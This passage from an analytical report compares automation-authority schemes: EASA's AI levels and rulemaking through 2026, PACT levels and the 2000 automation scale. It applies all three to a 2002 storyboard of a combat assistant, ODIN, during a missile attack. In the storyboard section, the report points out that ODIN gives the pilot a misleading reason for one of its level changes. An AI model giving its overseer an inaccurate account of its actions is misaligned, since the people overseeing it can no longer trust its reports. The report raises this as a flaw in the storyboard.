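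Interdependence analysis also has gaps. The row describes what the pilot and the assistant can do but not what they are authorised to do, such as whether the assistant may fly the route if the pilot doesn't respond. The tables grow quickly, since rating two possible performers on five tasks with six subtasks each takes 60 assessments. Many of the ratings are expert judgements, and a pilot who plans well in quiet airspace may deserve a different rating under attack.

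There is little evidence that the approach produces better designs. Johnson's group used it to design how operators would work with a humanoid robot, and the team won a simulated robotics contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2013. The win shows that engineers can use the approach on a demanding project with a deadline. But nobody built a version of the interface without it for comparison, and such a skilled team might have won anyway.

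Levels and interdependence analysis can work together. In his 2019 slides, Kaber recommends using levels for a system's early concept and coactive design for detailed design and testing. For a combat assistant, the analysis can limit which levels a contract may contain. If the analysis shows that the pilot has no way to see an evasive turn coming, PACT 4 should not be available for that task, since the veto would be useless.

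## The EASA AI levels, 2020 to 2026

EASA's levels come from its 2020 AI Roadmap. They began as something close to milestones, a use of levels that the Defense Science Board disliked. EASA says they match the order in which most manufacturers planned to introduce artificial intelligence: first to assist people, then to work with them as a team, then to act with more autonomy. EASA now also uses the levels when approving systems that contain learned software. A company seeking approval works out its system's level, which helps determine what evidence the company has to supply.

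### From a roadmap to proposed rules

Roadmap 1.0 defined AI as any technology that appeared to emulate human performance. It identified four "building blocks" of trustworthy AI, but it was a plan and imposed no requirements. In December 2021, EASA published practical guidance in Concept Paper Issue 01, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*. The guidance took about a year and a half to develop, including ten weeks of public consultation, and covered only systems that assist a person.

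EASA promised to extend the guidance to Level 2 in 2022. It published the finished version in March 2024 as Issue 02, presented as guidance for systems that take decisions automatically under human oversight (EASA, 2024). Issue 02 also split Level 2 into 2A and 2B, giving the scheme its six levels.

Roadmap 2.0 (May 2023) widened the plan from machine learning to include logic-based software, statistical methods and combinations of these. It also reported that certification projects were already using EASA's concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements that an authority sets when its existing rules don't cover a novel design. However, EASA describes Issue 02 as neither definitive nor detailed guidance.

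EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* makes Issue 02 the basis for binding rules. The task first produced Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the NPA's detailed specifications respond to the European Union's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation period. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second NPA in 2026 to fit this general framework into the regulations for each part of aviation.

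In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (software that reasons from explicit rules or stored knowledge). Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under Roadmap 2.0.

| Document | Date | Levels covered | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap 1.0 | 2020 | Outlines the general levels | Replaced by Roadmap 2.0 |
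| Concept Paper Issue 01 | December 2021 | 1 | Replaced by Issue 02 |
| Roadmap 2.0 | May 2023 | Outlines the general levels | Current plan |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | 1 and 2 | Latest finished guidance, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | 1 and 2 | Proposal |
| Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Adds 3 | Draft; comments closed on 12 August |
| Second NPA | Planned for 2026 | Not announced | Probably unpublished |

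The last entry is an inference. In September 2026, EASA described its AI work to a conference of civil aviation directors in Kuala Lumpur (EASA, 2026). Its list of recent work includes NPA 2025-07 and the proposed Issue 03 but no second NPA. David Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates the current phase from 2024 to 2027, so a delay of some months would still fit the plan.

The timeline for bringing the higher levels into service is less clear. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or any Level 3B system until 2050. EASA's own comments in the article contain no such dates.

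### The six levels

EASA built its levels on the 2000 model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which divides work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The European research project HARVIS had added a distinction between automation that supports a person in one of these functions and automation that performs the function itself. EASA then divided the second kind by how much control the end user keeps. The end user is the person who works with the system in service, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller.

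The levels apply to an AI-based system, which EASA defines in Issue 02 as a system with at least one part that contains a machine-learning model:

| Level | What the system contributes | End user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Support for acquiring or analysing information | Full | Predicting how a situation will develop |
| 1B, human assistance | Support for decision-making | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
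| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Directed decisions and automatic action | Full | Continuing an automatic landing that the pilot can still abandon |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decisions and action | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks and goals with the pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decisions and action | Limited, upon alerting | A fleet of drones whose operator can end one drone's flight after an alert |
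| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decisions and action | Not applicable | None given |

In the table, "directed" means that the end user can check every decision and intervene in every action. "Supervised" means that the end user can still intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions fairly independently, and the user and system share a picture of the situation. "Safeguarded" means that the end user can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it. "Non-supervised" means that no end user takes part.

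EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval. The usual sense is broader and includes the right to stop or override someone else's action. At Level 2A, a landing system can decide to continue the approach without asking, so it has some authority by EASA's definition, but the pilot has full authority in the table at that level. The definition and the table are consistent only if "full" means that the pilot can overrule every decision, not that the pilot makes every decision.

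Level 1B also covers a wide range of designs. A system that shows the pilot every available option is at 1B, and so is one that selects a few and hides the rest. The pilot decides in both cases, but has only a few options to choose from in the second.

By September 2026 EASA was describing four general levels instead of three. The new Level 0 covers AI that gathers and analyses information automatically, with no direct end user and no link to a decision. Software that sorts maintenance records overnight might belong there. A cockpit assistant has a pilot as its end user, so it would normally start at Level 1.

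### Who carries out the action

In its overview of the levels, EASA separates Level 1 from Level 2 by who implements decisions. At Level 1, the end user makes all the decisions, with support from the system, and implements all the actions. At Level 2, the system can select and implement actions, while the end user keeps full oversight and can override the system at any time. Level 2A also includes systems that implement a decision the end user has made, such as an assistant that configures the aircraft for the approach the pilot has chosen.

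A note in the detailed guidance of Issue 02 contradicts this. It allows a Level 1 AI-based system to implement actions automatically, depending on how the operator intends to use it, and states that this does not affect the classification.

If a pilot accepts a suggested radio frequency and the system then tunes the radio, the overview classes the system as Level 2A because it implements the action. Under the note, it could stay at 1B because it has decided nothing. The same question arises for any assistant that acts only with consent, including one that turns the aircraft. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, so 2A is the safer answer. It also makes more sense, because a system connected to the radio or the flight controls can do things that a display cannot.

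Level 2A does not distinguish between consent and veto. An assistant can be at 2A whether it waits for approval before extending the flaps or extends them unless the pilot intervenes.

### When the system has full authority

Level 3 begins where the end user can no longer intervene in everything the system does. The system has full authority to make and implement decisions, either under remote monitoring (3A) or with no end user involved (3B). At 3A the end user can override the system, but only where safety requires it.

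This boundary also affects who is accountable. EASA holds that Levels 1 and 2 leave the existing arrangements unchanged, and that the end user at Level 2 remains accountable for the operation. For Level 3, it accepts that the transfer of authority needs separate consideration.

A system that acts before an on-board pilot can intervene doesn't fit easily into Level 2 or Level 3. For example, a learned system might apply the brakes when another aircraft crosses the runway, and even a pilot who is watching closely may have no chance to stop the braking before it begins. If Level 2 requires that the pilot can actually intervene, this system doesn't qualify. But Issue 02 associates Level 3A with remote monitoring, and EASA's announcement of the proposed Issue 03 describes Level 3 as opening the way to operations in which the end user is remote or absent. The braking system probably belongs at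 3A because of its authority, even though the pilot is on board.

EASA seems aware of the general difficulty. In Kuala Lumpur it told other authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. An applicant who claims Level 2 for a fast-acting system will probably be asked for reaction times.

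The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would set a lower limit. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could seem to give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. This would rule out Level 2B, where the system by definition takes over some authority, and the automatic decisions allowed at Level 2A.

Conventional automation already makes some decisions in airliners. On some Airbus aircraft, for example, the autopilot can fly a collision-avoidance manoeuvre that no pilot chose. The association therefore needs a reason to treat learned software differently. The association says nobody can adequately trace how some learned systems reach their outputs. That is a good reason to demand more evidence, but it supports a permanent ban only if the evidence can never be good enough.

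### Goals, tasks and who holds them

Issue 02 has a separate vocabulary for how the pilot and the system divide their work, because an AI level doesn't describe this. A goal is the purpose of the team's effort. A task is a discrete, complete activity. A high-level task is a group of tasks that contributes to the goal, described at the highest level at which the person and the system interact.

EASA illustrates these terms with a Level 2B system. The goal is to manage the flight profile, and one high-level task is to descend the aircraft. The system takes responsibility for speed and operates the throttle and airbrakes. The pilot takes responsibility for attitude (the angle at which the aircraft flies) and trim, and does not interfere with the throttle.

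Under EASA's rule, the end user or the system can hold a task, but not both at once. A task can pass from one to the other, and each can hold several tasks. The rule avoids dangerous confusion in which the pilot and the system both move the throttles, or each assumes that the other is doing it.

Tasks assigned separately to the pilot and the system can still depend on each other. If the pilot lowers the nose, the aircraft speeds up and the system has to reduce thrust or extend the airbrakes. The pilot needs to know when the system is running out of ways to slow the aircraft, and the system would do better if it could predict a steeper descent. Interdependence analysis is meant to find this kind of dependence, which the allocation of tasks doesn't record.

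EASA's instruction not to interfere with the throttles presumably means that the pilot normally leaves them alone, since at Level 2B the end user must be able to intervene in every action of the system. If the pilot does take the throttles, the system has to recognise the intervention and hand over the task, or the pilot and the system will both be controlling thrust.

### Allocation schemes and patterns

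The allocation scheme is the set of all tasks that can be assigned to either the end user or the system. The allocation pattern is the set of tasks assigned to the system at a particular time.

EASA's example is a system that manages altitude. Its scheme might include moving the horizontal control surfaces, extending and retracting the flaps, setting a reference altitude and engaging the autopilot, and setting thrust. The system has no access to functions that don't affect altitude. The scheme stays the same between cruise and the initial climb, but the pattern changes. In cruise the system may only monitor and manage speed to hold the altitude. During the initial climb it may control the flaps, ailerons, thrust, attitude and speed.

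The ailerons are a little surprising, because they mainly roll the aircraft and EASA doesn't name them in its description of the scheme. That description ends in "etc.", which is harmless in an illustration, but an applicant's specification needs a closed list so that a reviewer can tell whether the system has exceeded its scheme.

At Level 2A, the division of tasks between the pilot and the system is predefined, whereas at Level 2B they can redistribute tasks in real time as they work towards a shared goal. Level 2B therefore depends on communication, which EASA does not consider essential at 2A. For example, EASA's virtual co-pilot can use natural language to discuss a change of strategy with the pilot.

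A predefined pattern can change during a flight. Designers might decide in advance, for example, that the system will handle one set of tasks in the climb and another in cruise. This seems to count as 2A, although Issue 02 doesn't state it explicitly. On that reading, the important difference is whether the division of tasks is decided before the flight or the pilot and the system can work out a new one during it.

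This matters to an engineer who has to produce evidence. If each of four tasks can belong to either the pilot or the system, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns and 16 × 15 = 240 possible changes from one pattern to another. A 2A system with one pattern for the climb and one for cruise uses two of the 16. A 2B system could reach all of them unless its designers add restrictions.

### How a mixed system gets its level

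A cockpit assistant may predict traffic, suggest frequencies and configure the aircraft for landing. Separately, these functions would be at 1A, 1B and 2A. Section C.2.1.4 of Issue 02 gives the whole AI-based system one level, which is the highest that any of them reaches:

system's AI level = highest level among its high-level tasks

The assistant is therefore at 2A. It stays at 2A during a cruise in which it only predicts traffic, because the classification is based on its full capability, not on what it is doing at the time. EASA contrasts these static AI levels with automation scales, whose levels can change during an operation.

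The level applies to the system, but the applicant determines it by examining high-level tasks. EASA warns against splitting the system into smaller functions. For example, a neural network might adjust a camera hundreds of times a minute so that the pilot can see the runway. The system is Level 1A, because it supplies information that supports the pilot's high-level task of seeing the runway. Classified alone, the network would seem to be Level 3B, because it makes and implements decisions that nobody supervises. The rule removes the ambiguity that the MIT nut program exposed in the 1978 scale.

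The applicant also leaves out tasks that people perform alone and tasks that belong to systems without machine learning. A conventional autopilot has no AI level, however much of the flying it does. Two aircraft that divide the work with their pilots in the same way may therefore appear quite different in EASA's scheme if only one uses machine learning.

An assistant's level can depend on where the applicant draws the system's boundary. EASA tells applicants to follow the definition of a system used in their part of aviation, and for aircraft it cites a standard that defines a system as related items arranged to perform one or more specific functions. A company could present its assistant as a single system at 2A, or as two systems, with the frequency suggestions at 1B and the landing configuration at 2A. The software could be nearly identical in both cases, but the frequency suggestions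 would face fewer requirements if presented separately. Separating the systems is reasonable if they are independent, but the authority has grounds to object if they share a learned model or a display.

Issue 02 refers to the "migration" of a system between Levels 2A, 2B and 3A. Since a system's level is static, this most likely means that the system is redesigned from one version to the next and classified again each time.

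NPA 2025-07 appears to keep the same approach. EASA told Halldale that the proposal classifies AI systems by their level of authority, with the effect on safety as an additional criterion. The questions EASA suggested to other authorities in September 2026 still begin with the high-level task a system is intended to support.

### How the level selects the evidence

Issue 02 turns the level into work for the applicant through its objectives. An objective is something the applicant should establish, such as a description of how the end user and the system divide their tasks. The objectives belong to four building blocks:

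- Trustworthiness analysis describes the system and assesses its safety, security and ethical effects.
- AI assurance covers the data, the learning process and the checking of the trained model. It also covers recordings for investigators and explanations for engineers.
- Human factors for AI covers what the end user needs in order to understand the system, work with it and deal with its errors.
- AI safety risk mitigation deals with the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain the model.

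The trustworthiness analysis is always necessary in full. For the other three blocks, Chapter D of Issue 02 adjusts the work to the AI level and the assurance level. The AI level determines which objectives apply to a system. For instance, objectives about how a person and a machine work as a team are of little use for a system that only improves a picture. The assurance level, which depends on how severe a failure would be, then adjusts the objectives that apply.

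Waller marks some ethics objectives as applying from Level 1 upwards and others only from Level 2. Their subjects include loss of skill, unfair bias and people's attachment to the machine.

The two inputs can change separately or together. Suppose a learned system suggests a taxi route on a map. It is at Level 1B, and if the crew can easily notice a bad route, the safety assessment may rate its failure as minor. Letting the system select the route on the flight management display might raise it to 2A without making the failure any worse. Letting it steer the aircraft as well leaves the AI level at 2A, but a wrong turn onto an active runway could now be catastrophic, so the assurance level changes.

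EASA's scheme usefully separates how much authority a system has from how dangerous it is. On a single scale that combined them, a harmless system with a lot of authority would have to rank above or below a dangerous one with little, and either order would be misleading.

### Limits on criticality and learning

EASA doesn't yet accept learned software in the most critical places. Issue 02 sets its limits by the item development assurance level (IDAL), which runs from A for the most severe failures down to D for minor ones, with equivalent limits for air traffic systems:

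| Type of learning | How the model learns | Position in Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | From examples that people have labelled | Accepted at first only if the AI part contains no item at IDAL A or B |
| Unsupervised | From data without labels | Accepted at first only at IDAL D |
| Reinforcement | By trial and error, with rewards | Not covered |
| Online, of any type | Continues to learn in service | Not covered; the model must be frozen at approval |

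EASA gives practical reasons for the first two limits. It has little operating experience with its guidance, and it does not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the objectives at the highest criticality. One such objective concerns generalisation bounds, which are calculated limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. Methods for calculating these bounds are even less mature for unsupervised learning.

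In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes develop an item to a lower assurance level because an independent item protects the aircraft if the first one fails. EASA's Issue 02 does not allow this reduction for items inside the part of the system that contains the learned model. The taxi system that steers towards runways would therefore be unacceptable at first if its learned part needed IDAL A, even though Issue 02 covers Level 2A.

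These limits have changed little since. According to Unmanned Airspace, NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning, knowledge-based software and generative AI for later. EASA told Halldale that the proposal also limits criticality at first and does not permit learning in service. A manufacturer can instead retrain the model on the ground and introduce the new version as a controlled, documented change.

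The proposed Issue 03 also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Adding symbolic AI would bring in software like the pilot's adviser in the Cognitive Cockpit, which would have had no AI level under Issue 02. But Issue 03 is a draft concept paper, far from an accepted means of certification, and the rulemaking still follows the narrower scope of Issue 02.

### An aircraft that taxis itself

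Issue 02 describes several cockpit projects to which EASA and its partners have partly applied the guidance, including Daedalean's visual landing guidance system, a radio-frequency assistant, Boeing's automatic taxi system, and Proxima, a hypothetical case of teamwork between pilot and machine. The systems range from decision support for the pilot to a machine partner.

The Boeing project, which EASA and the company worked on under an innovation partnership contract, is the most relevant to an assistant that acts. It continued after Issue 02 came out. For the AI Days conference in August 2025, EASA scheduled a two-hour session in which four Boeing speakers presented their investigation of an AI-based taxi system (EASA, 2025).

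In taxiing, for example, a system that shows the crew an obstacle is at Level 1A, one that recommends stopping is at 1B, and one that stops the aircraft under the crew's supervision is at least at 2A. The oversight required at Level 2 is plausible here because the aircraft moves slowly enough for the crew to intervene in most cases. It is much less plausible for a system that has to act within a second.

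EASA uses such cases to verify that applicants can meet its objectives. The cases are useful evidence about the guidance, because engineers who apply a definition to a real design soon discover where it is unclear. They are weaker evidence about the safety of the designs, since applying only some of the draft objectives falls well short of certification. They also do not show that another company would classify the same system the same way. A better check of consistency would be to give several teams one description of the taxi system and compare the levels they assign.

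### The three tests

EASA's scheme gives different answers to the three tests depending on whether one uses the AI level or the allocation of tasks.

The AI level cannot give different tasks different levels at the same moment, because the whole system takes its highest level. An allocation pattern can assign each task separately, but only to the end user or the system. It cannot record that the system may advise on one task, needs consent for another and acts on a third unless the pilot objects. An applicant could add this to each task's description, but would have to borrow the terms from elsewhere.

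The AI level doesn't help describe changes in flight, because EASA deliberately made it static. Patterns are much more useful. In the altitude example, the same system holds different tasks in the climb and in cruise, and the fixed scheme sets an outer limit on any change. But a pattern, like one of Sheridan's levels, describes the division of tasks at a given time, not how the pilot takes back control of the flaps halfway through their movement.

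The scheme only partly meets the test of who may trigger a change and which changes are barred. It bars the system from holding a task outside the envelope. Inside the envelope, a 2A system follows what its designers defined in advance, while at 2B the end user and the system can both readjust the division of tasks. If they disagree, the end user prevails, because Level 2 requires that the end user can intervene in every decision or action of the system. But the definition of 2B doesn't specify which events may lead the system to take or hand over a task, and it bars no particular change inside the envelope.

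Applicants could write the missing rules in the concept of operations, a document that Issue 02 calls for and that describes how people will use the system. It must set out the task allocation and the operating scenarios, including those in which the system performs badly. EASA defines a scenario as a sequence of actions that responds to a triggering event, so an applicant could list the events that move a task from the pilot to the system and back. But the definition does not require a list of the events that trigger a change of authority. An applicant could describe a 2B system's tasks thoroughly and still omit the circumstances in which the system may take control of the throttles, unless the regulator asked for them.

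## One missile attack written in all three schemes

The clearest way to compare the schemes is to describe the same events in each. An annex to Taylor and colleagues' paper describes the British missile attack almost second by second and gives PACT levels for most of the assistant's actions. Translating those levels into the 2000 scale and EASA's terms shows which differences between tasks also appear in those schemes.

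### The attack

The 2002 story is set between 2015 and 2020. A pilot named Dell has attacked an airfield and is flying home alone, by hand, at 450 knots and 100 to 300 feet above the ground. His combat assistant, ODIN, combines the three modules of the Cognitive Cockpit.

At 16:06:30 the radar warning receiver detects an SA-8, a mobile system that fires surface-to-air missiles. ODIN warns of a possible air defence network and then deals with five tasks:

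- Jamming is at PACT 3. ODIN offers to jam the radar and begins when Dell accepts. If he rejects the offer or does nothing, the jammer stays off.
- The beam manoeuvre is at PACT 2. This is a turn that puts the radar at right angles to the aircraft's path, which makes the aircraft harder to track. ODIN suggests turning right, and Dell flies the turn.
- Chaff release starts at PACT 5 and drops to PACT 4 because less than 30 per cent of the chaff remains. ODIN announces the release and goes ahead if Dell accepts or does nothing.
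- Launching a decoy, a small drone that imitates an aircraft, is at PACT 3.
- Switching the jammer off again is at PACT 5.

The timeline fits jamming, the turn and the chaff release into about six seconds.

At 16:06:39 ODIN reports that the chaff dispenser has failed, and Dell looks down to switch it off and on. A missile is now approaching, and ODIN fires flares under PACT 5. The Cognition Monitor detects that Dell is looking at the chaff controls, so ODIN repeats the warning "Missile left, unknown" until he acknowledges it. ODIN's evasive turn is also automatic under PACT 5, but Dell interrupts it with his own turn five seconds before impact. An infrared countermeasure sets off the missile 200 metres away.

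At 16:06:46 a missile radar locks on to the aircraft. Jamming is now at PACT 4, so ODIN starts it unless Dell objects. ODIN also issues a PACT 2 prompt to turn and break the lock. The next missile explodes close enough to damage the aircraft. An automatic system check at PACT 5 finds a fuel leak. Cabin pressurisation then fails, which limits the aircraft to 20,000 feet. A fuel transfer fault leaves Dell without enough fuel to get home as planned.

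ODIN calculates new routes. Re-routing is at PACT 2, so ODIN shows Dell two routes to a diversion airfield and recommends route A. He asks for more information on both, then accepts A, which requires a climb to 20,000 feet and a new heading.

### When the pilot shows strain

Dell accepts the route but doesn't begin the climb. He hasn't answered a suggestion to drop his external fuel tanks either, and he keeps studying the route display while the aircraft loses height. From these signs ODIN infers that he is under stress and less able to cope. It changes five levels under rules that he agreed to when planning the mission:

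- Flight control rises from PACT 1 to PACT 2, and ODIN tells Dell to check his altitude.
- Ground-collision avoidance rises from PACT 2 to PACT 3, and ODIN tells him to check the flight plan.
- Electronic countermeasures, which include jamming, rise from PACT 3 to PACT 4, because the new route crosses an area that another missile system covers.
- Flares rise from PACT 3 to PACT 4 for the same reason.
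- The missile avoidance manoeuvre drops from PACT 3 to PACT 2, because fuel is short.

Dell has already begun the climb when ODIN makes the last three changes. He asks about them, and ODIN answers "Reduced pilot capacity". This answer is misleading about the avoidance manoeuvre, which changed because of the fuel.

Lowering the avoidance manoeuvre from PACT 3 to PACT 2 is also questionable. At PACT 3, ODIN could not turn the aircraft without Dell's approval, so the lower level saves fuel only if he would approve turns too readily. The change also means that Dell, whom ODIN has just judged to be struggling, has to fly any evasive turn by hand.

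PACT 3 looks too low for ground-collision avoidance. An aircraft descending at five degrees and 450 knots from 200 feet hits the ground in about three seconds. At this level, the automatic pull-up waits for approval from a pilot who may not know that he is descending. Taylor and colleagues raise the task to PACT 4, but only for a pilot who knows that he is disoriented. The unaware pilot is in more danger but gets less help. The Cognition Monitor can detect little wrong with him, but a rule could use the aircraft's height and rate of descent instead of an assessment of the pilot.

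The attack and the re-routing have better support than the disorientation. Squadron Leader O'Dell flew the events in the timelines, from the first radar warning to Dell's question about the pressurisation. The disorientation, which Taylor and colleagues added later, is only a paper walkthrough.

### Disagreements within the storyboard

The text, tables and timelines of the paper give different levels for some tasks:

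- ODIN fires flares and starts the evasive turn at PACT 5 during the attack, but the later text puts both tasks at PACT 3 for the flight home, which includes the attack.
- Jamming is already at PACT 4 when the radar locks on at 16:06:46, but the strain later raises electronic countermeasures to PACT 4 from PACT 3.
- For a pilot who is unaware of being disoriented, a table of countermeasures leaves the defensive aids at PACT 3. The story and its timeline raise jamming and flares to PACT 4.
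- For a pilot who knows that he is disoriented, the same table raises the defensive aids to PACT 4, but the timelines drop electronic countermeasures from PACT 3 to PACT 2.

Rules that Taylor and colleagues don't mention could explain the first two. Perhaps an approaching missile raises the flares task from PACT 3 to PACT 5, a radar lock raises the jamming task from PACT 3 to PACT 4, and both return to PACT 3 when the threat ends. A contract could easily contain such rules.

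The drop to PACT 2 looks like a mistake. A pilot who can barely control the aircraft would also have to operate the jammer, which contradicts the paper's advice to raise the level of every critical system for a pilot in the worst condition. A programmer who followed the timeline would still implement the drop.

### The same events in the other two schemes

Only the PACT column in the table below comes from Taylor and colleagues. The other columns are interpretations based on the published definitions, and neither Parasuraman and colleagues nor EASA has classified these events. The numbers from the 2000 scale refer to decision selection.

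The EASA columns need two assumptions. ODIN's tactical advice came from knowledge-based software, which has no AI level under Issue 02, so the table assumes a successor that uses a learned model for every task. EASA also classifies whole systems, while the table rates each task as if it were the system's only function. This is artificial, but it shows how well the AI levels distinguish between tasks.

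| Task | PACT | 2000 scale | EASA level if classified alone | Who holds the task in EASA's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First radar warning** | | | | |
| Start jamming | 3 | 5 | 2A | System |
| Fly the beam manoeuvre | 2 | 4 | 1B | Pilot |
| Release chaff | 5 → 4 | 7 → 6 | 2A | System |
| Launch the decoy | 3 | 5 | 2A | System |
| Stop jamming | 5 | 7 | 2A | System |
| **Missile approaching** | | | | |
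| Fire flares | 5 | 7 | 2A or 3A | System |
| Evade automatically | 5, until Dell interrupts | 7 | 2A | System → pilot |
| **Radar lock** | | | | |
| Start jamming | 4 | 6 | 2A | System |
| Turn to break the lock | 2 | 4 | 1B | Pilot |
| **Damage and re-routing** | | | | |
| Check the aircraft's systems | 5 | No number | 1A | System |
| Choose a route | 2 | 3 or 4 | 1B | Pilot |
| **Pilot under strain** | | | | |
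| Control the flight path | 1 → 2 | No number → 4 | 1B | Pilot |
| Avoid the ground | 2 → 3 | 4 → 5 | 1B → 2A | Pilot → system |
| Use electronic countermeasures | 3 → 4 | 5 → 6 | 2A | System |
| Fire flares | 3 → 4 | 5 → 6 | 2A | System |
| Avoid a missile | 3 → 2 | 5 → 4 | 2A → 1B | System → pilot |

An actual EASA classification would replace the whole fourth column with one level, at least 2A, for the entire flight.

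### Entries that could be different

Re-routing has features of both level 3 and level 4 on the 2000 scale, because ODIN narrows the choice to two routes (level 3) and recommends one (level 4). The 1978 scale fits better because its level 3 covers a computer that finds options and suggests one.

The entries at level 7 depend on ODIN always reporting what it has done. PACT 5 doesn't guarantee such reports, so level 8 or 9 is possible. Level 7 is the most likely because the timeline includes messages such as "Chaff deployed" for other tasks.

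The system check has the highest PACT level and the lowest EASA level in the table. It is at PACT 5 because it runs by itself, and at EASA Level 1A because it only gives Dell information about the aircraft. In the 2000 model it is highly automated information analysis, a function for which Parasuraman and colleagues provided no numbered levels. A high PACT level therefore doesn't imply much authority over the aircraft unless the task affects the aircraft.

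The tasks at PACT 3 are at 2A because ODIN operates the equipment, though Issue 02 is inconsistent on this point and could also allow 1B. EASA allows each task only one holder, but at PACT 3 Dell approves the jamming and ODIN performs it, so the last column lists whichever of them performs the task as its holder.

Flares at PACT 5 are the hardest entry to assign to an EASA level. Dell can stop the dispenser, but the first flares may already be gone. This case resembles the learned braking system, which fits 3A better than 2A, and EASA's rule for doubtful cases also favours 3A. However, 3A would let Dell stop the flares only in particular safety cases, and the storyboard sets no such limit. The evasive turn is easier to place at 2A because Dell interrupts it in time.

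A task can also move towards 3A without changing its PACT level, because the pilot has less time. In the worst case that Taylor and colleagues illustrate, the aircraft has rolled 145 degrees and is pointing 18 degrees below the horizon at 1,000 feet when the automatic recovery begins at PACT 4. If it is still flying at 450 knots and descending at that angle, it will hit the ground in a little over four seconds. A disoriented pilot is unlikely to make good use of a veto in that time, so in practice the arrangement is closer to PACT 5.

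### Advice on request

At the start of the story, flight control is at PACT 1, so ODIN advises Dell only if he asks. No level of the 2000 scale describes this. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance, and at levels 2 to 4 it offers assistance without being asked. Level 8 includes the condition "if asked", but it applies to reports after the computer has acted.

PACT 1 could be described on the 2000 scale as a rule for changing levels. The task stays at level 1, rises to level 4 when the pilot asks a question, and returns to level 1 after the answer. This rule describes the behaviour accurately but is not part of the scale, so a contractor given a specification that said only "level 1" would have no reason to build the advice function.

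In the storyboard, the difference matters most when the change happens. Dell doesn't know that he is losing height, so he doesn't ask for advice about his altitude. At PACT 1 he would therefore hear nothing from this task, whereas at PACT 2 ODIN tells him to check. EASA's level 1B covers both cases.

### Consent and veto in EASA's Level 2

Jamming is at PACT 3 at 16:06:30 and at PACT 4 at 16:06:46. If Dell says nothing both times, the jammer stays off the first time and comes on the second. No message in the storyboard tells him that the effect of his silence has reversed. The 2000 scale shows the reversal as a move from level 5 to level 6, but in EASA's scheme the task is at 2A both times.

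EASA's guidance deals with approvals and vetoes elsewhere. Objective HF-04 in Issue 02 requires a system to ask the end user for a cross-check when procedures call for its decision to be validated. Under the accompanying text, a 2A system should give feedback early enough for the user to double-check or veto what it does. An applicant could use this objective to specify consent for jamming and a veto for chaff. But someone who knows only that both tasks are at 2A cannot tell what happens if the pilot doesn't respond.

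EASA states that the AI level is meant to provide a consistent reference across aviation and to help adjust the evidence EASA requires. Air traffic control, maintenance and cockpit systems all have to fit the same few levels, and a finer scale might be hard to apply to all of them. It would be a mistake to use the AI level to describe the pilot's authority.

EASA's scheme also distinguishes an assistant that negotiates the division of tasks from one that follows a contract, which the other two schemes don't do. Two assistants could have the same PACT levels and the same levels on the 2000 scale throughout the attack, but different EASA levels. One follows a contract and is probably at 2A. The other is at 2B because it offers to fly the evasive turn while Dell restarts the chaff dispenser, and the two of them agree on this aloud. PACT can record that the pilot or a rule changed a level, but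 it doesn't rank an assistant that works out a new division of tasks above one that applies an old one.

### Is a pre-agreed change predefined or dynamic?

The contract-following assistant is hard to classify as 2A or 2B because EASA describes the allocation pattern as predefined at 2A and dynamic at 2B. Dell agreed to the rules before the flight, which fits 2A, but ODIN changes the levels during it, which fits 2B.

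Most of the changes don't raise the question, because the pattern shows only who holds each task. The storyboard has six announced changes of level, counting the chaff release. Only two move a task between Dell and ODIN. ODIN takes over ground-collision avoidance, and Dell takes over missile avoidance. If approving an action counted as a separate task, the changes for electronic countermeasures and flares would also alter the pattern, since ODIN would no longer need Dell's approval. But EASA wants each task to be "discrete and complete", and an approval alone hardly seems to be a complete activity.

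The argument for 2A is that ODIN follows a rule that stays fixed as conditions change during the flight. The contract already specifies who avoids the ground when the pilot is under strain, so ODIN doesn't have to work this out. EASA's altitude system might similarly have one set of tasks for the climb and another for cruise. Collaboration at 2B also requires the pilot and the system to share an understanding of the situation and readjust their strategy together, whereas ODIN applies the new levels and informs Dell without consulting him.

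EASA's definition of authority can support the same conclusion. A party has authority if it can decide without the other's approval. Dell approved these changes when he planned the mission, so on this view ODIN carries out his decision an hour later.

The case for 2B begins with the trigger, "reduced pilot capacity", which ODIN infers from Dell's gaze, his physiological signals and the tasks he hasn't done. Two assistants with the same contract but different monitors could give the same pilot different tasks at the same moment. The rule is predefined, but the allocation depends on what the system infers in flight. Dell also approved only the general rule, and he might well have disputed that he was unfit at 16:07:30.

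ODIN also has much in common with Proxima, EASA's hypothetical Level 2B partner for a pilot. EASA suggests that Proxima might detect the pilot's state through eye tracking, skin conductivity, and heart and brain signals, among other means. Both assistants can answer spoken questions. Sensors and speech aren't enough to establish that ODIN is 2B, however. EASA classifies Proxima as 2B because of its shared goals, its natural language, its partial authority over decisions, and its ability to adjust strategies and the allocation of tasks in real time. ODIN can explain route A, but the storyboard doesn't show it revising the route in response to an argument from Dell.

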